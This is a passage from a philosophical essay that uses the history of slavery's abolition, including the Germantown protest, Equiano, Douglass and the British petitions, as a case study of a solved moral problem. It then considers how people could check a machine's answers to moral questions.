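For much of history, slavery was legal across large parts of the world. Today hardly anyone defends it, although some people still practise it illegally. Slavery is a good candidate for a moral problem that people have solved, so it may show what a solution looks like.

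In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to their fellow Quakers, pointing out that Christians who accept the golden rule cannot buy and sell people, since nobody wants to be a slave. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it on, and the higher meetings set it aside. The Quakers of Philadelphia didn't forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Brazil followed in 1888.

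The Germantown argument was short, anyone could check it, and it began from a rule that its readers already accepted. Yet even the Philadelphia Quakers took 88 years to act on its conclusion. If a machine had written the protest, the protest's failure to persuade people in 1688 would not have shown that it was wrong. We therefore can't use quick agreement as the test of a solution.

Much of the resistance came from people with money at stake. Caribbean planters and the merchants of Liverpool and Bristol warned that abolition would ruin British trade and benefit France. They also insisted on their property rights, and the 1833 law gave slave owners £20 million in compensation but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The enslaved people had seen what was wrong with their situation without two centuries of reflection. The question remained open mainly among people who would not be harmed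 by a wrong answer. This gives some support to the hope that an impartial machine would detect moral errors that people with a stake in the question miss.

Campaigns and revolts preceded the laws that ended slavery. In Britain, campaigners interviewed sailors and printed a diagram of hundreds of people packed into a slave ship. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his autobiography in 1789. Nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. Enslaved people also fought for their freedom, most successfully in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince the British parliament that slavery could not last. Historians still argue about how much economic change contributed to abolition.

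The sceptic might say that a change in who counted as fully human settled the question. The British campaign's emblem showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Such a change may well have mattered among people in Britain who had never met a slave. They knew that Africans were biologically human, but the diagram and Equiano's book may have helped them see Africans as fully human, which Gaita's M failed to do with the Vietnamese mothers.

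It is less clear that slaveholders lacked this knowledge. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, declined to argue that a slave is a man, because slaveholders had already admitted it by holding slaves responsible under criminal law, as nobody does with cattle. He said that Virginia would execute a black man for any of 72 crimes, but a white man for only two of them. Some people also opposed slavery without believing in full equality. In a series of debates in 1858, Abraham Lincoln called slavery wrong but denied that he wanted social and political equality between the races.

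So a fuller recognition of other people's humanity was part of what changed, but a person could reject slavery without it, and many who partly had it kept their slaves. This gives the sceptic only limited support. A machine could have drawn the diagram of the ship or compared Virginia's penalties, but it couldn't honestly have written Equiano's book, because readers were moved partly by the fact that he had lived through what he described.

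Three reasons support calling the rejection of slavery a solution and not just a change of attitude. First, defenders of slavery relied on false claims, such as that enslaved people were content. Second, what they stood to gain can explain their beliefs, whereas many abolitionists gained nothing from their view and some risked their lives for it. Third, and perhaps most important, the people with the most to lose finally took part in the argument. Fitzhugh's views were consistent, but the workers he proposed to enslave had not consented. None of this would convince a committed relativist, but most people would consider it good evidence.

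People could look for similar evidence in a machine's answer to a moral problem by asking whether it explains why intelligent people got the question wrong, and whether it stands up to objections from the people it would leave worse off. Adam could at least put the machine's answer to the families of the three people waiting for organs. The check is much weaker for population ethics, because many of the people most affected have not been born, and neither we nor a machine can ask them.
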